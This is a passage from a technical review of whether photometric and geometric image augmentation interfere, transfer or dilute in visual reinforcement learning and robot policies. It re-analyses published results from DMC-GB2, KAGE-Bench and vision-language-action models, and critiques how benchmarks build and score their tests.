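| GR00T N1.5 | None | 90.4 | 87.7 | 50.4 | 39.4 | 62.3 | 66.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | Overlay | 87.3 | 88.0 | 59.3 | 34.0 | 61.6 | 66.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | Shift | 93.1 | 92.5 | 58.4 | 58.8 | 77.1 | 76.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | Both | 87.7 | 91.4 | 55.8 | 42.3 | 67.5 | 69.0 |

(The layout tests rearrange the objects. That changes the world and not just the image, so they belong to neither family.)

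The clearest possible case of interference is GR00T N1.5 with overlay, whose success with moved cameras fell from 39.4 to 34.0 per cent, a loss of 20 tasks out of 376. If the tasks are independent, testing alone gives the difference a standard error of 3.5 points, so a 5.4-point drop is unremarkable even before allowing for variation between training runs. Grooten and Vanschoren trained each configuration only once, so their results provide no direct measure of that variation.

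Their other results suggest that it amounts to several points. When they varied the strength of the overlay for π0.5, success under new lighting was 94.2 per cent at α = 0.1, 90.1 at 0.25 and 96.9 at 0.5. A smooth effect of strength would be unlikely to produce a dip in the middle, and the rise from 90.1 to 96.9 is too large for testing noise to explain. Overlay also appeared to lower GR00T N1.5's success with new textures, from 90.4 to 87.3 per cent. Overlay and new textures are both photometric, so a conflict between photometric and geometric robustness can't explain that loss. Losses of this size probably mean little.

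π0.5 went the other way. Overlay raised its camera success from 45.7 to 55.1 per cent, and it did better than the unaugmented model at all five overlay strengths. With one model down by 5 points and the other up by 9, the case for interference is weak.

The shift results are evidence against the claim that robustness does not transfer. Shifting the critic's images raised success under sensor noise by 13.7 points for π0.5 and by 8.0 for GR00T N1.5. GR00T N1.5 also gained 4.8 points with new lighting and 2.7 with new textures, though the texture gain amounts to only seven tasks. As one would expect, its largest gain came with moved cameras, where success rose from 39.4 to 58.8 per cent, a rise of more than five times the standard error from testing.

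It is less clear what transferred. The augmentations probably affected the actor only through the critic's value estimates. Better estimates may simply help the policy learn the task better, which would improve its performance under every kind of change. In that case, geometric robustness did not cause the gain under sensor noise, which is a photometric change.

Dilution has the most consistent support. The combination averaged 5.8 points less than overlay alone on π0.5 and 7.0 points less than shift alone on GR00T N1.5. Both gaps are well above the noise from re-testing a finished model, which reached 1.77 points on GR00T N1.5. With moved cameras, the combination scored 9.3 points below shift alone on one model and 16.5 below on the other. On average, it still beat no augmentation by 2 points on one model and 3 on the other. π0.5 therefore seems to show both dilution and transfer in both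 directions, though single training runs are limited evidence for either.

### One family or both in small agents

Small agents take less compute to train, which let Almuzairee and colleagues do five runs per task. Their results allow a comparison between agents trained on one family of augmentations at a time and agents trained on all six strong augmentations. Training on all six applies one at random to each image, so those agents see each family half as often in the same million steps. The results below average the published scores over six tasks and six test conditions.

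| Agent | Geometric tests: trained on geometric only | Geometric tests: trained on both | Photometric tests: trained on photometric only | Photometric tests: trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SADA | 705 | 690 | 752 | 658 |
| SVEA | 331 | 232 | 668 | 527 |
| Naive augmentation | 456 | 217 | 642 | 246 |

The agent trained on one family scores higher in all six comparisons, but the margins vary widely. Adding the second family lowered SADA's geometric score by 2 per cent and its photometric score by 12 per cent, while naive augmentation's scores fell by 52 and 62 per cent. All three methods use the same network, so if the two kinds of robustness competed for encoder capacity, one would expect the drops to be more similar. Most of the naive agent's drop therefore looks like a failure to learn from a hard mixture, which a better training method mostly avoids.

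SADA's geometric loss is probably larger than 15 points. The geometric-only agent's average includes the walking run that seems to have failed, and its ball-in-cup scores vary almost as widely. On the other four tasks, that agent averaged 699, while the agent with both families averaged 653.

The gap is also widest on the hardest tests. Across all six tasks, the two agents were level under rotation alone, but under the harder combination of rotation and shift, the geometric-only agent scored 549 and the other agent scored 455.

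An agent trained with strong augmentations can score lower than one trained without them. On the cheetah-running task with mildly changed colours, DrQ, which uses only a weak shift, scored 341. SADA scored 252 when trained on both families of augmentation and 368 when trained only on photometric ones. When the colours changed more, DrQ fell to 178, while SADA trained on both families fell only to 239. Excluding tests that combine new colours with video, the cheetah task with mild colour changes is the only one of 60 pairings of task and condition in which DrQ scored higher than SADA trained on both families.

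Cheetah-running is also the only one of the six tasks that the researchers rate as medium rather than easy. SADA's average score on it over the six photometric conditions was 280 with photometric augmentation alone and 158 with both photometric and geometric augmentation. A likely reason for the drop is that a harder task leaves less training time to spare. Scenes with mildly changed colours resemble the training scene, so scores on them mostly reflect how well the agent can run at all, and an agent that spent much of its training on rotated images may run less well. Training for two or three million steps would test this. If the gap shrank, that would mean adding geometric augmentation slows learning.

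The drop from 341 to 252 is not evidence of interference between families, because the agent that scored 252 had trained on both. Showing interference would require testing the geometric-only agent in the mildly recoloured scene and finding that it scores below 341. Almuzairee and colleagues tested their geometric-only agents on shifts and rotations and their photometric-only agents on colours and videos, but tested neither group on the other kind of change. Their experiment can therefore measure dilution but not transfer or interference. The missing comparison would require only new test runs of the trained agents.

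### Training on one family and testing on the other

The clearest test across photometric and geometric changes used a real robot. In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a policy to pick up a named object from a counter, using more than 115,000 human demonstrations. They trained one version without augmentation, one with random crops, one with photometric distortion and one with both. The distortion changed brightness, saturation, hue and contrast, added noise and blanked out patches. They then changed one factor at a time, such as the lighting, the pattern on the counter or the angle of the robot's head, which carries the camera.

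Random crops helped most with new camera angles and new table textures. Xie and colleagues call the gain with textures surprising, since a crop changes no colours. For this augmentation and test, the result is evidence against both interference and a lack of transfer between geometric and photometric robustness. Photometric distortion also helped with new table textures, as one would expect.

Each version had only 24 trials with new camera angles and 36 with new table textures, so the standard errors near a 50 per cent success rate are 10 and 8 percentage points respectively. Small differences between the four versions therefore cannot be distinguished from chance, although the direction of the texture result is still informative. The version with both augmentations was far from robust. It succeeded in 91.7 per cent of trials without changes, 52.8 per cent with new table textures and 45.8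 per cent with new camera angles.

Crops probably help with textures through ordinary regularisation. When the picture keeps shifting position, the network can't memorise exact pixel patterns, including the pattern of the counter. In reinforcement learning, small shifts keep the critic from fitting noise in its own targets, but that can't explain the benefit here because a policy trained by imitation has no critic. Any augmentation that makes memorising harder could help somewhat with changes outside its own family.

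In simulation, Xie and colleagues varied lighting, textures, objects, camera position and table position together across the training scenes. As the number of training scenes rose from 5 to 100, the loss of success in new scenes shrank for every factor, from as much as 40 percentage points to less than 10. Robustness to colours and to camera position therefore improved together. Success in the training scenes fell slightly, as one would expect if variety takes up learning capacity, and the researchers suggest that a larger network would fit the varied scenes better.

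Robustness can also fail to transfer from one photometric change to another. *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation* includes walking and standing tasks with a video in the background. DrQ, which uses only small shifts, scored 682 on walking and 873 on standing. SVEA scored 612 and 795 with random convolution, but 819 and 961 with random overlay. The standard deviations for convolution range from 70 to 144, so its lower scores than DrQ's may be due to chance. But convolution gave no visible benefit, even though both it and the video background count as photometric changes. An experiment that used convolution to represent all photometric augmentation, and video backgrounds to represent all photometric tests, could show an apparent trade-off that has nothing to do with geometry.

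### Texture bias as a possible mechanism

Research on image classification offers a reason to expect interference. Networks that classify photographs rely heavily on texture, meaning surface patterns such as fur or scales, where people rely on shape. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked which parts of training produce this habit. They trained networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then tested them on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a knife with the skin of an elephant. For each network they calculated

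shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers),

ignoring answers that matched neither. A ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, named the shape in 11.7 per cent of the images and the texture in 48.4 per cent, which gives a shape bias of 11.7/60.1, or 19.5 per cent.

That network had trained on random crops. When the researchers replaced these with a fixed crop from the centre, its shape bias rose to 28.4 per cent. Shape bias also rose in the three other networks they tried. They attribute this to random crops often showing only part of an object, which makes its outline an unreliable clue but leaves textures such as fur recognisable. Colour distortion, by contrast, raised the shape bias of the network trained on random crops from 19.5 to 25.8 per cent. Adding noise raised it to 30.7.

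If this argument holds for control, geometric augmentation would teach a policy to rely on textures, so new textures would reduce its performance more. Photometric augmentation should make a policy rely more on shape, but the argument gives no reason to expect this to make the policy less robust to camera movement.

The robot results don't fit this prediction. Crops improved success with new table textures on the real robot, and shifts slightly improved GR00T N1.5's success with new textures. The one apparent loss across families came from overlay in the camera tests, where the argument predicts no harm. The VLA results can't test the mechanism, since a frozen backbone can't acquire a new texture bias. The real-robot result is stronger evidence, and it suggests that if crops did increase the policy's reliance on texture, some other benefit outweighed the harm.

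The effect might be weak or absent in control because the image shifts used there are milder than the crops in the ImageNet experiments. Each of those crops covered between 8 and 100 per cent of the picture, 54 per cent on average, and was then enlarged to full size. Even SADA's 16-pixel shift keeps about two-thirds of the picture, and shifting does not enlarge it. Milder crops also did less harm in classification. In a network that also trained with colour distortion, blur and noise, shape bias rose from 36.1 to 48.7 per cent when Hermann and colleagues raised the smallest allowed crop from 8 to 64 per cent of the picture.

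How much a network relies on texture also depends on the task. Fur helps a classifier identify a dog's breed, but a control policy cannot read the angle of a walker's knee from its texture. Hermann and colleagues found that convolutional networks can learn to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture when the labels are based on shape, and they attribute the texture bias mainly to the ImageNet data. Even their texture-biased networks contained information about shape. A simple classifier using features from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older network, identified the shape in the mixed images in 77.9 per cent of cases and the texture in 65.6 per cent. An actor that needs shape could presumably learn to read it from such features.

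Later work supports the claim that classifiers rely on texture, but doesn't test how augmentation affects that reliance. In *Err on the Side of Texture*, Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024) studied ordinary photographs instead of artificial mixtures. They recorded which objects a classifier predicted for images of pure texture, and used the results to assign a texture to each photograph. Among photographs chosen because classifiers confidently mislabel them, more than 90 per cent had a texture that the classifier did not mainly associate with the true object.

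That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the method assigns a texture to each photograph by comparing the classifier's output for the photograph with its outputs for the pure textures. If the classifier labels a snake as a honeycomb, the method will tend to assign a texture that goes with honeycombs, whatever the snake looks like. People choosing among four textures agreed with the method in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance, so the method does detect something visible. But the study does not test control policies or compare augmentations.

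Research on robot manipulation gives a more direct reason for doubt. *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?* (2023) compares 15 pretrained vision models on ten simulated tasks under new lighting, new textures and added objects. Among the vision transformers, a model's "emergent segmentation ability" predicted its robustness better than its shape bias, measured on images with conflicting shape and texture. Emergent segmentation ability is how well a model separates objects from their surroundings without being trained to do so, and perhaps this is what helps a robot under new textures. If reliance on texture were the main cause of failure, models with a high shape bias should have coped best. The 15 models differ in many other ways, though, so this comparison doesn't show that texture bias is harmless.

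An experiment could test whether geometric augmentation increases texture bias in control policies too. One could train two policies to reach for a patterned block and leave a plain cylinder alone, one with strong image shifts and one without, and then swap the surfaces so that the cylinder is patterned and the block is plain. If the policy trained with shifts reached for the cylinder more often than the other policy did, the shifts would have increased its texture bias.

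### Choosing the type and strength of augmentation

Augmentation strength complicates all of these comparisons, because an augmentation can look useless if it is too weak or harmful if it is too strong. Grooten and Vanschoren tried five overlay strengths on π0.5, again with the critic only and with one run per strength.

| Overlay strength α | Training tasks | Camera | Sensor noise | Average over altered scenes |
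|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 | 45.7 | 40.7 | 73.9 |
| 0.10 | 96.0 | 50.5 | 53.0 | 77.0 |
| 0.25 | 93.8 | 52.4 | 55.6 | 77.0 |
| 0.50 | 98.0 | 55.1 | 67.8 | 81.7 |
| 0.75 | 94.8 | 59.8 | 60.4 | 80.6 |
| 0.90 | 93.2 | 51.3 | 51.6 | 76.6 |

Moderate overlay strength did best, but performance varied very little with strength. At α = 0.9, two pixels that differ by 200 in the original differ by only 20 before the overlay adds its own pattern, but the model still did no worse than without augmentation. Grooten and Vanschoren suggest that the critic can still detect the faint scene beneath many different overlays. In addition, half of the critic's loss came from clean images, so it had good training data even when the altered image was useless.

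The sweep casts doubt on the researchers' view that dilution occurred because overlay and shift together altered the images too much. Overlay at α = 0.5 with a small shift averaged 75.9 per cent, slightly less than overlay at α = 0.9, which obscures the scene far more. Either the combination causes some more specific difficulty or that run was unlucky. The researchers also applied both augmentations to the same image, whereas SADA draws one strong augmentation per image and never mixes the families. Choosing overlay or shift at random for each image would show whether the loss comes from combining them.

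Grooten and Vanschoren recommend that designers who can use only one augmentation choose the one that resembles the changes their model handles worst. π0.5 was weakest under sensor noise and improved most with overlay, which alters appearance, while GR00T N1.5 was weakest with moved cameras and improved most with shifts. The recommendation is sensible because a model has the most room to improve where it fails most often.

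However, the only evidence for this rule comes from the two models that suggested it, and its details are uncertain. π0.5's success rates under sensor noise and with moved cameras were only 5 points apart, so a slightly different baseline run would have reversed the advice. Its best result with moved cameras, 59.8 per cent, came from an overlay, while shifts reached 57.7 per cent. On GR00T N1.5, shifts did almost as well as overlay under sensor noise, at 58.4 against 59.3 per cent. Matching the augmentation to the weakness is a reasonable first guess when the budget covers only one training run. If it covers two, it is safer to train the model once with each augmentation and compare the results on altered scenes that are not reused in the final test.

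## Measuring the two kinds of robustness separately

Designers must measure a policy's weakness before they can match the augmentation to it. For several years the most popular tests altered only colours and backgrounds, so they could not reveal a geometric weakness. Newer benchmarks also move the camera, or rotate and shift the image, but their scores depend heavily on how researchers build the test conditions and average the results.

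### From colours and videos to camera movement

Two projects in 2020 changed the appearance of simulated tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite for testing. *Measuring Visual Generalization in Continuous Control from Pixels* (2020) added more varied graphics and found that recent methods for learning image features did not perform well across them, although augmentation looked promising. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (Hansen and Wang, 2020) introduced the DMControl Generalization Benchmark (DMC-GB), in which an agent trains in one fixed scene and then attempts the same task with random colours or a video playing in the background. Each change has an easy and a hard level.

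DMC-GB became a standard test. In their 2022 survey, Ma and colleagues compared eleven methods by their scores with random colours and video backgrounds, and concluded that strong augmentations such as random convolution and overlay were necessary. These augmentations and both tests were photometric, so a method that had learned to tolerate rotation would not have scored any higher for it. Hansen and Wang moved the camera in a separate robot-arm test, but they changed the lighting and textures at the same time, so a low score there cannot be attributed to any one of these changes.

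*The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) varies the camera separately from object colours and background videos. A number β between 0 and 1 sets the strength of each change. It limits the camera's roll and the two angles that fix its position to 90β degrees each, and its distance to between (1 − 0.5β) and (1 + 1.5β) times the original. At β = 0.2, these limits are 18 degrees and 0.9 to 1.3 times the original distance. For colours, β is the most that each of an object's red, green and blue values can change, on a scale from 0 to 1. All three kinds of change can stay fixed for an episode or vary from frame to frame. Rolling the camera only rotates the image, but the other camera changes alter the viewpoint in three dimensions.

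Two years later, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced *RL-ViGen*, which extended this kind of testing to locomotion, tabletop manipulation, driving, indoor navigation and control of a robot hand. They distinguish changes in appearance, camera view, lighting, scene structure and the robot's body. As they point out, the last two also alter the dynamics or the available actions, so these are not purely visual shifts.

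None of the eight algorithms did best everywhere. In navigation, the best agent used an encoder pretrained on photographs. In driving, it was one trained on images with some of their spatial frequencies removed. When the robot hand's camera moved a long way, almost the only agent that could handle the change was one trained to focus on the pixels that matter most to its decisions. But the main comparisons combine appearance with lighting. They also test camera views only on the robot hand and scene structure only in driving, so a difference between two categories may reflect a difference between two domains.

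### How DMC-GB2 builds and scores its tests

Almuzairee and colleagues argue that poor geometric robustness had gone unnoticed because existing benchmarks mostly tested photometric changes. Their extension of DMC-GB, called DMC-GB2, gives the two families equal space. Almuzairee, Hansen and Christensen, in *DMControl Generalization Benchmark 2*, the public release of the code, list the conditions:

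| Family | Conditions, each at an easy and a hard level |
|---|---|
| Geometric | Rotation; shift; rotation and shift together |
| Photometric | New colours; background video; new colours and video together |

The videos for the hard levels come from RealEstate10K, a public collection of clips. The scoring works as follows:

1. Train an agent for one million steps in the ordinary scene of one task.
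2. Run the finished agent for 100 episodes under each of the 12 conditions, without further training.
3. Average the reward per episode, which can reach 1,000, to get one score per condition.
4. Repeat with five random seeds, and report the mean and standard deviation for each pairing of task and condition.
5. Average the 36 pairings in each family, six tasks by six conditions, to get a geometric and a photometric score.

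Evaluating one method therefore requires 30 training runs and 36,000 test episodes. To compare SADA with its three main competing methods, Almuzairee and colleagues use Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have unequal variances, and they set a stricter significance threshold because they make several comparisons. They also publish the mean and standard deviation for every pairing, so other researchers can regroup the results.

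Regrouping the conditions is worthwhile because four of the six photometric conditions include video, so the photometric score largely measures tolerance of video. DrQ, which trains with only weak shifts, averages 539 on the two conditions with new colours alone and 214 on the four with video, so its photometric score of 322 describes neither group well.

### Two agents that change places

Combining the families loses still more information. Almuzairee and colleagues also report an average over all 12 conditions, and two of their agents show how misleading it can be. One is the actor-only agent, and the other is SADA with a naive actor update, in which the critic evaluates the actor from altered images.

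| Agent | Geometric | Photometric | Average of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor-only | 655 | 432 | 543 |
| Naive actor update | 410 | 581 | 496 |

The actor-only agent leads by 245 points on geometric tests but trails by 149 on photometric ones. Its average lead of 47 points therefore doesn't reflect its performance on either kind of test.

Which agent scores higher also depends on how the photometric and geometric tests are weighted. If photometric tests count for a share w of the total, the actor-only agent scores 655 − 223w and the naive agent scores 410 + 171w. The two are equal when w is about 0.62. A robot bolted to a factory floor may meet new lighting every day but a displaced image only once a year, so the naive agent is the better choice for it despite having the lower average. A purely photometric benchmark such as DMC-GB sets w to 1 and would probably have ranked the naive agent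 first.

### KAGE-Bench: one visual factor at a time

Even a separate photometric score combines many kinds of change. Cherepanov and colleagues designed KAGE-Bench to separate them. The benchmark uses a platform game with 93 adjustable settings and consists of 34 pairs of configurations, each with one for training and one for testing. The two configurations in a pair have the same level, physics and reward, and differ in only one visual setting.

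The justification is their theorem that a policy acting on images is equivalent, in any one rendering of the game, to a policy acting on the hidden state. If J is the expected total reward, and Ω and Ω′ are two renderings, it follows that

J(π, Ω) − J(π, Ω′) = J(π_Ω) − J(π_Ω′).

The left side is the loss that researchers measure when they change the picture. The right side compares two state policies in one unchanged game, so the whole loss must come from the altered setting. The same holds for distance travelled and success, because both depend only on the sequence of hidden states.

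The theorem assumes that the policy has no memory, and their agent satisfies this because it sees only one frame at a time. It also assumes that the renderer draws each image independently given the hidden state. Suppose a level has three gaps, with one attempt at each, and the agent always jumps against a black background and never against a white one. If the background is chosen with equal probability for each frame, the equivalent state policy jumps half the time and clears all three gaps in one episode out of eight, but if the background is chosen once per episode, the agent clears them in one episode out of two. In tests with several background colours, Cherepanov and colleagues keep one colour for a whole episode, so the theorem applies to each colour separately and the results can be averaged.

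They trained a standard PPO agent with ten seeds per pair, for 25 million steps each. At regular intervals they ran 128 episodes in the training configuration and 128 in the altered one. The table groups the 34 pairs by the kind of setting that changes. The drops are relative, so a fall in the success rate from 0.90 to 0.42 counts as a drop of 53.3 per cent.

| What changes | Pairs | Success, training scene | Success, altered scene | Drop in success | Drop in distance |
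|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters (brightness, hue, noise and others) | 9 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 86.8% | 11.7% |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 80.5% | 20.8% |
| Colour of the layout | 1 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 62.8% | 4.0% |
| Background | 10 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 53.3% | 30.5% |
| Distracting figures | 6 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 30.9% | 4.0% |
| Agent's appearance | 5 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 21.1% | 2.4% |

The same kind of agent can tolerate a change in its own character's appearance but fails almost completely when a filter changes the whole image, so photometric robustness evidently involves more than one ability.

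The effects also varied widely within each group. Among the filters, rotating the hue by 180 degrees cut success by 98.8 per cent, but merging pixels into blocks cut it by only 34.3 per cent. Seven moving shapes that looked just like the agent cut success by 92.0 per cent, while a crowd of other characters drawn from 27 designs made no difference. The effect of a background also depended on which backgrounds the agent had seen in training. On purple, lime and indigo backgrounds, success fell by 98.9 per cent for an agent trained only on black and by 18.8 per cent for one trained on red, green and blue.

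The order of the groups is less informative than the individual pairs. Cherepanov and colleagues chose the pairs after a pilot study with the same kind of agent, keeping some that caused severe failures and some that had little effect. A different selection or milder filters could have produced a different order, and they warn against treating the order as a universal ranking.

KAGE-Bench also contains no shifts, rotations or changes of perspective, leaving them to future work. The theorem would cover them, since it places no limit on how the picture changes. For now, the benchmark can compare one photometric change with another, but not photometric with geometric robustness.

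### The best checkpoint and the last one

KAGE-Bench and DMC-GB2 also differ in which version of an agent they score. Researchers using DMC-GB2 test the finished agent. For KAGE-Bench, Cherepanov and colleagues record the highest value each measure reached during training, then average these maxima over the seeds. They do this because they want to know whether a method could close the gap in principle, and because performance in the altered scene may peak at different times in different runs.

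The highest score measured across several checkpoints is biased upwards. If an agent's true success rate in an altered scene stays at 10 per cent through 20 checkpoints, and each checkpoint is tested on 128 episodes, each measured rate has a standard error of 2.7 percentage points and the highest of the 20 will average about 15 per cent. This bias favours methods whose performance fluctuates more during training. The highest distance and the highest success rate may also come from different checkpoints, in which case no single agent achieved both.

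The rule makes the failures in the table more convincing, because even the best checkpoints reached only 11 per cent success under filters. It is less suitable for choosing a policy to deploy. Picking a checkpoint by its score in the altered scene uses the test to make the choice, so the score is no longer strictly zero-shot. Picking it by its score in the training scene, or taking the last checkpoint, avoids this problem.

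### Rewards that hide a failed task

In KAGE-Bench, the agent succeeds if it travels 490 units, nearly the whole length of the level. The reward function adds reward for each new unit of progress and subtracts it for jumps, elapsed time and standing still. An agent that stops just short of 490 units therefore fails but keeps almost all of its reward for progress.

Two of the pairs show how far reward and success can diverge. Replacing one background picture with another lowered reward by 170 points and the number of successes by 9.6 per cent. Changing the layout from cyan to red lowered reward by slightly less, 161 points, but lowered the number of successes by 62.8 per cent. Judged by reward alone, the two changes look about equally harmful. With strong colour jitter, average progress rose by 3.6 per cent while success fell by 91.3 per cent.

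An agent can also lose little reward because it was already failing in the training scene. Success rates alone are not enough either, because the fixed rule of running right and jumping succeeds more than half the time but incurs large penalties for its jumps. Cherepanov and colleagues therefore report reward, success, distance and progress together.

The tasks in DMC-GB2 have only graded rewards, and a failing agent scores higher on some tasks than on others. Under the hardest mixture of rotation and shift, DrQ scored 147 on the standing task and 1 on the finger-spinning task. It may have failed equally badly at both, since a walker that is falling over can still collect some reward.

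Stone and colleagues measured this floor by training an agent with the camera turned backwards, so that it could see nothing relevant to its task. In their medium benchmark, with colours, camera and background all changing during the episode, the best method averaged 103 points out of 1,000, barely more than the agent with the backwards camera. Without that comparison, 103 points might have been mistaken for a weak ability to ignore the distractions.

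### Tests that resemble the training images

An agent trained and tested on rotated images has not faced an unforeseen change. Batra and Sukhatme (2025) make the same criticism of photometric tests in *Zero shot Generalization of Vision-Based RL Without Data Augmentation*. Random convolution recolours the training images, and the test then recolours the scene. Random overlay adds unrelated pictures to the training images, and the test adds an unrelated video. In such cases, they argue, augmentation may bring the training images inside the range of the test images. A high score then measures how well the training covered the test, and they doubt that it shows an ability to extrapolate.

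The history of DMC-GB gives this some support, since Hansen and Wang introduced the benchmark and random overlay in the same paper. Batra and Sukhatme also provide experimental evidence. Their method uses no augmentation, only an encoder that pulls unfamiliar values back towards those seen in training. On four control tasks, it generally did worse than SVEA with overlays, though it sometimes matched it. Their method could beat SVEA when they trained SVEA with other augmentations instead of overlays, so part of SVEA's lead came from the overlay pictures.

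The criticism applies even more directly to the geometric half of DMC-GB2. Its test conditions are rotation, shift and both together, and the strong geometric augmentations have the same three names. SADA trains on rotations of up to 180 degrees, the largest possible. The table compares SADA's scores with DrQ's, averaged over the six tasks, and leaves out the two conditions that combine new colours with video.

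| Change | DrQ, easy | DrQ, hard | SADA, easy | SADA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 247 | 160 | 765 | 761 |
| Shift | 307 | 182 | 797 | 698 |
| Rotation and shift | 124 | 81 | 664 | 455 |
| New colours | 679 | 400 | 770 | 762 |
| Background video | 401 | 72 | 695 | 441 |

DrQ loses about a third of its score under the harder rotations, while SADA loses almost nothing. New colours also reduce DrQ's score substantially and SADA's negligibly. One would expect this if both levels lay within the range of SADA's training images. SADA still loses more than a third of its score on hard videos, so overlays of still pictures seem to cover them less well.

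Agents can still differ widely in how well they handle changes covered in training, however. Six of the seven agents that Almuzairee and colleagues compared had trained with the same augmentations, yet their geometric scores ranged from 217 to 690. The benchmark measures how well a method learns from altered images, which is useful to a designer who knows what changes to expect. It is a much weaker test of robustness to changes that nobody anticipated. Batra and Sukhatme add that covering every combination of irrelevant factors soon requires a large number of scenes: ten colour schemes, ten backgrounds and ten camera positions already make 1,000. A network may not need to see them all, but establishing that requires a test on combinations withheld from training.

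Testing for extrapolation requires transformations that were left out of training. One can train on shifts of up to 8 pixels and test on shifts of 16. A more demanding test withholds a whole operation, for example by training on shifts and rotations and testing on magnified images. Photometric and geometric tests need to be equally demanding in this respect. If the geometric tests repeat the training operations while the photometric tests use operations that only resemble those in training, as in DMC-GB2, the results will overstate geometric robustness relative to photometric robustness.

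### What "hard" means in each family

DrQ's scores in the table also show that the labels "easy" and "hard" do not mean the same thing in the two families. DrQ has no strong augmentation of either kind, so its scores roughly measure how disruptive each condition is. It scored 400 with hard colours but only 247 with easy rotations. A policy may therefore do better on the hard photometric conditions than on the hard geometric ones simply because the photometric changes are milder.

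The comparison with DrQ is rough, because DrQ trains with shifts of a few pixels and so has a slight advantage in the shift tests. It is still safer than comparing raw scores. SVEA scored 232 on the geometric tests and 527 on the photometric ones, a gap of 295 points. Relative to DrQ, it gained 48 points on the geometric tests and 205 on the photometric ones, a gap of 157. SVEA still improves photometric robustness more, but nearly half of the gap in its raw scores was already present in DrQ.

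A continuous scale of strength allows a better comparison. Stone and colleagues trained agents without distractions and then increased one type of distraction at a time. The best methods lost half their score at a camera strength of 0.2, at a colour strength of 0.6, and when the new background made up less than a tenth of the blend with the old one. These strengths are equally disruptive for those agents, so a benchmark could use them as its standard levels. They don't prove that agents are three times as robust to colour changes as to camera changes, because the two scales have no common unit.

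Such matching holds only for the agents used to set it. In the same experiment, agents based on the soft actor-critic algorithm tolerated colour changes better than those based on QT-Opt, so a colour level matched for one group would be too mild or too severe for the other. Plotting the score against the strength of each change avoids choosing a single level and shows whether performance declines gradually or collapses.

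### A test grid for both families

A sound experiment trains four versions of the same agent, applying augmentations at the same point in the algorithm in each, and tests every version under four kinds of condition. The grid below shows the 16 combinations and includes the scores that Almuzairee and colleagues published for SADA, with DrQ as the version without strong augmentation.

| Strong augmentation in training | Clean | Photometric | Geometric | Both changes at once |
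|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Tracked in training | 322 | 184 | Missing |
| Photometric only | Tracked in training | 752 | Missing | Missing |
| Geometric only | Tracked in training | Missing | 705 | Missing |
| Both | Tracked in training | 658 | 690 | Missing |

The two empty cells in the middle columns would show whether training on one family helps or harms robustness to the other. The clean column is needed to interpret the rest. A version that scores 400 in new colours and 420 in the training scene has hardly learned the task but ignores colour well, while one that scores 400 and 900 has learned the task well but is sensitive to colour. Dividing each altered score by the clean one separates these cases, provided that the clean score is well above the blind agent's.

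The last column is empty because DMC-GB2 combines changes only within a family. In practice, a camera may well be knocked and a lamp replaced at the same time, and separate tests may not predict the combined effect. If two changes acted independently, an agent that keeps 80 per cent of its score under one and 70 per cent under the other would keep 56 per cent under both. Stone and colleagues made this calculation for camera, colour and background changes in 16 combinations of method and setting, and the actual score was lower than predicted in all of them. In one, the agent kept 80, 97 and 87 per cent of its score under the separate changes, which predicts 68 per cent under all three together, but it kept only 42 per cent.

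Those agents had also trained with the distractions, so part of the shortfall may come from the difficulty of learning from such varied images. Testing the four finished versions in the grid would separate that difficulty from a failure at test time. Almuzairee and colleagues ran SADA on the Distracting Control Suite, where it beat the other methods. But the camera there moves in three dimensions, so that result can't replace a test on rotated or shifted images with new colours.

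Every cell should include the number of training runs and an interval for the mean. The interval must be calculated from the variation between training runs, which can't be measured by running 100 more episodes with the same agent. If the scores on a task have a standard deviation of 100 points between runs, detecting a true difference of 100 points with 80 per cent probability takes about 17 runs per version. Five runs are enough only for large effects. Publishing the score of each run also helps, because one failed run among five can lower the average by more than 100 points and look like a weakness of the method.

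For six tasks, four versions and 17 seeds, the grid needs 408 training runs. Testing adds little compute, since each trained agent can be tested under every condition. A fast simulator would make this practical, as Cherepanov and colleagues completed their 340 runs in about 500 hours of GPU time. Adding shifts and rotations to their game would be a way to fill the grid with little compute, but someone would first have to find a training method that can learn the game from shifted images. Their attempts with spatial augmentation failed to do this.

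## Camera viewpoint changes and large pretrained robot policies

Shifting or rotating an image treats the scene as flat. Real scenes have depth, so when someone knocks the camera's stand, near objects move further across the image than distant ones. Many large pretrained robot policies cope with new lighting or a new tabletop but fail after such a knock, even though the objects have not moved and the same arm movements would still complete the task.

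### Parallax, occlusion and the edge of the frame

As in the driving example, moving a camera sideways by d moves a point at distance Z by Fd/Z pixels in the image, where F is the focal length in pixels. With F = 200 and a move of 10 centimetres, a cup half a metre away moves 40 pixels and a shelf two metres away moves 10. Shifting the whole image cannot reproduce this difference, called parallax. A 40-pixel shift, for example, would place the cup correctly but move the shelf 30 pixels too far. The new spacing between the cup and the shelf also resembles what the camera would show from its old position if someone had moved the cup.

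Parallax also changes what is visible. If the camera moves left, everything in the image moves right, and the cup moves 30 pixels farther than the shelf behind it. The cup then hides anything on the shelf that was within 30 pixels of its right edge and uncovers a strip on its left. Warping the original image cannot supply the uncovered pixels. Objects can also leave the frame. The edge of a 224-pixel-wide image is 112 pixels from the centre, so a cup that starts 80 pixels right of centre moves out of view, while a book on the shelf that starts at the same position in the image stays in view.

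A camera that turns on the spot causes no parallax, because a point's position in the image depends only on its direction from the camera. Rolling the camera about its viewing axis rotates the picture. With a focal length of 200 pixels, turning the camera sideways by 10 degrees moves a point in the centre by 200 × tan 10°, or 35 pixels, whatever its distance. A flat warp of the image can reproduce such a turn, except at the edges. However, cameras on stands rarely turn exactly on the spot. If a camera one metre from a table orbits it by 15 degrees while facing it, the camera travels 26 centimetres.

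### Small offsets and large orbits

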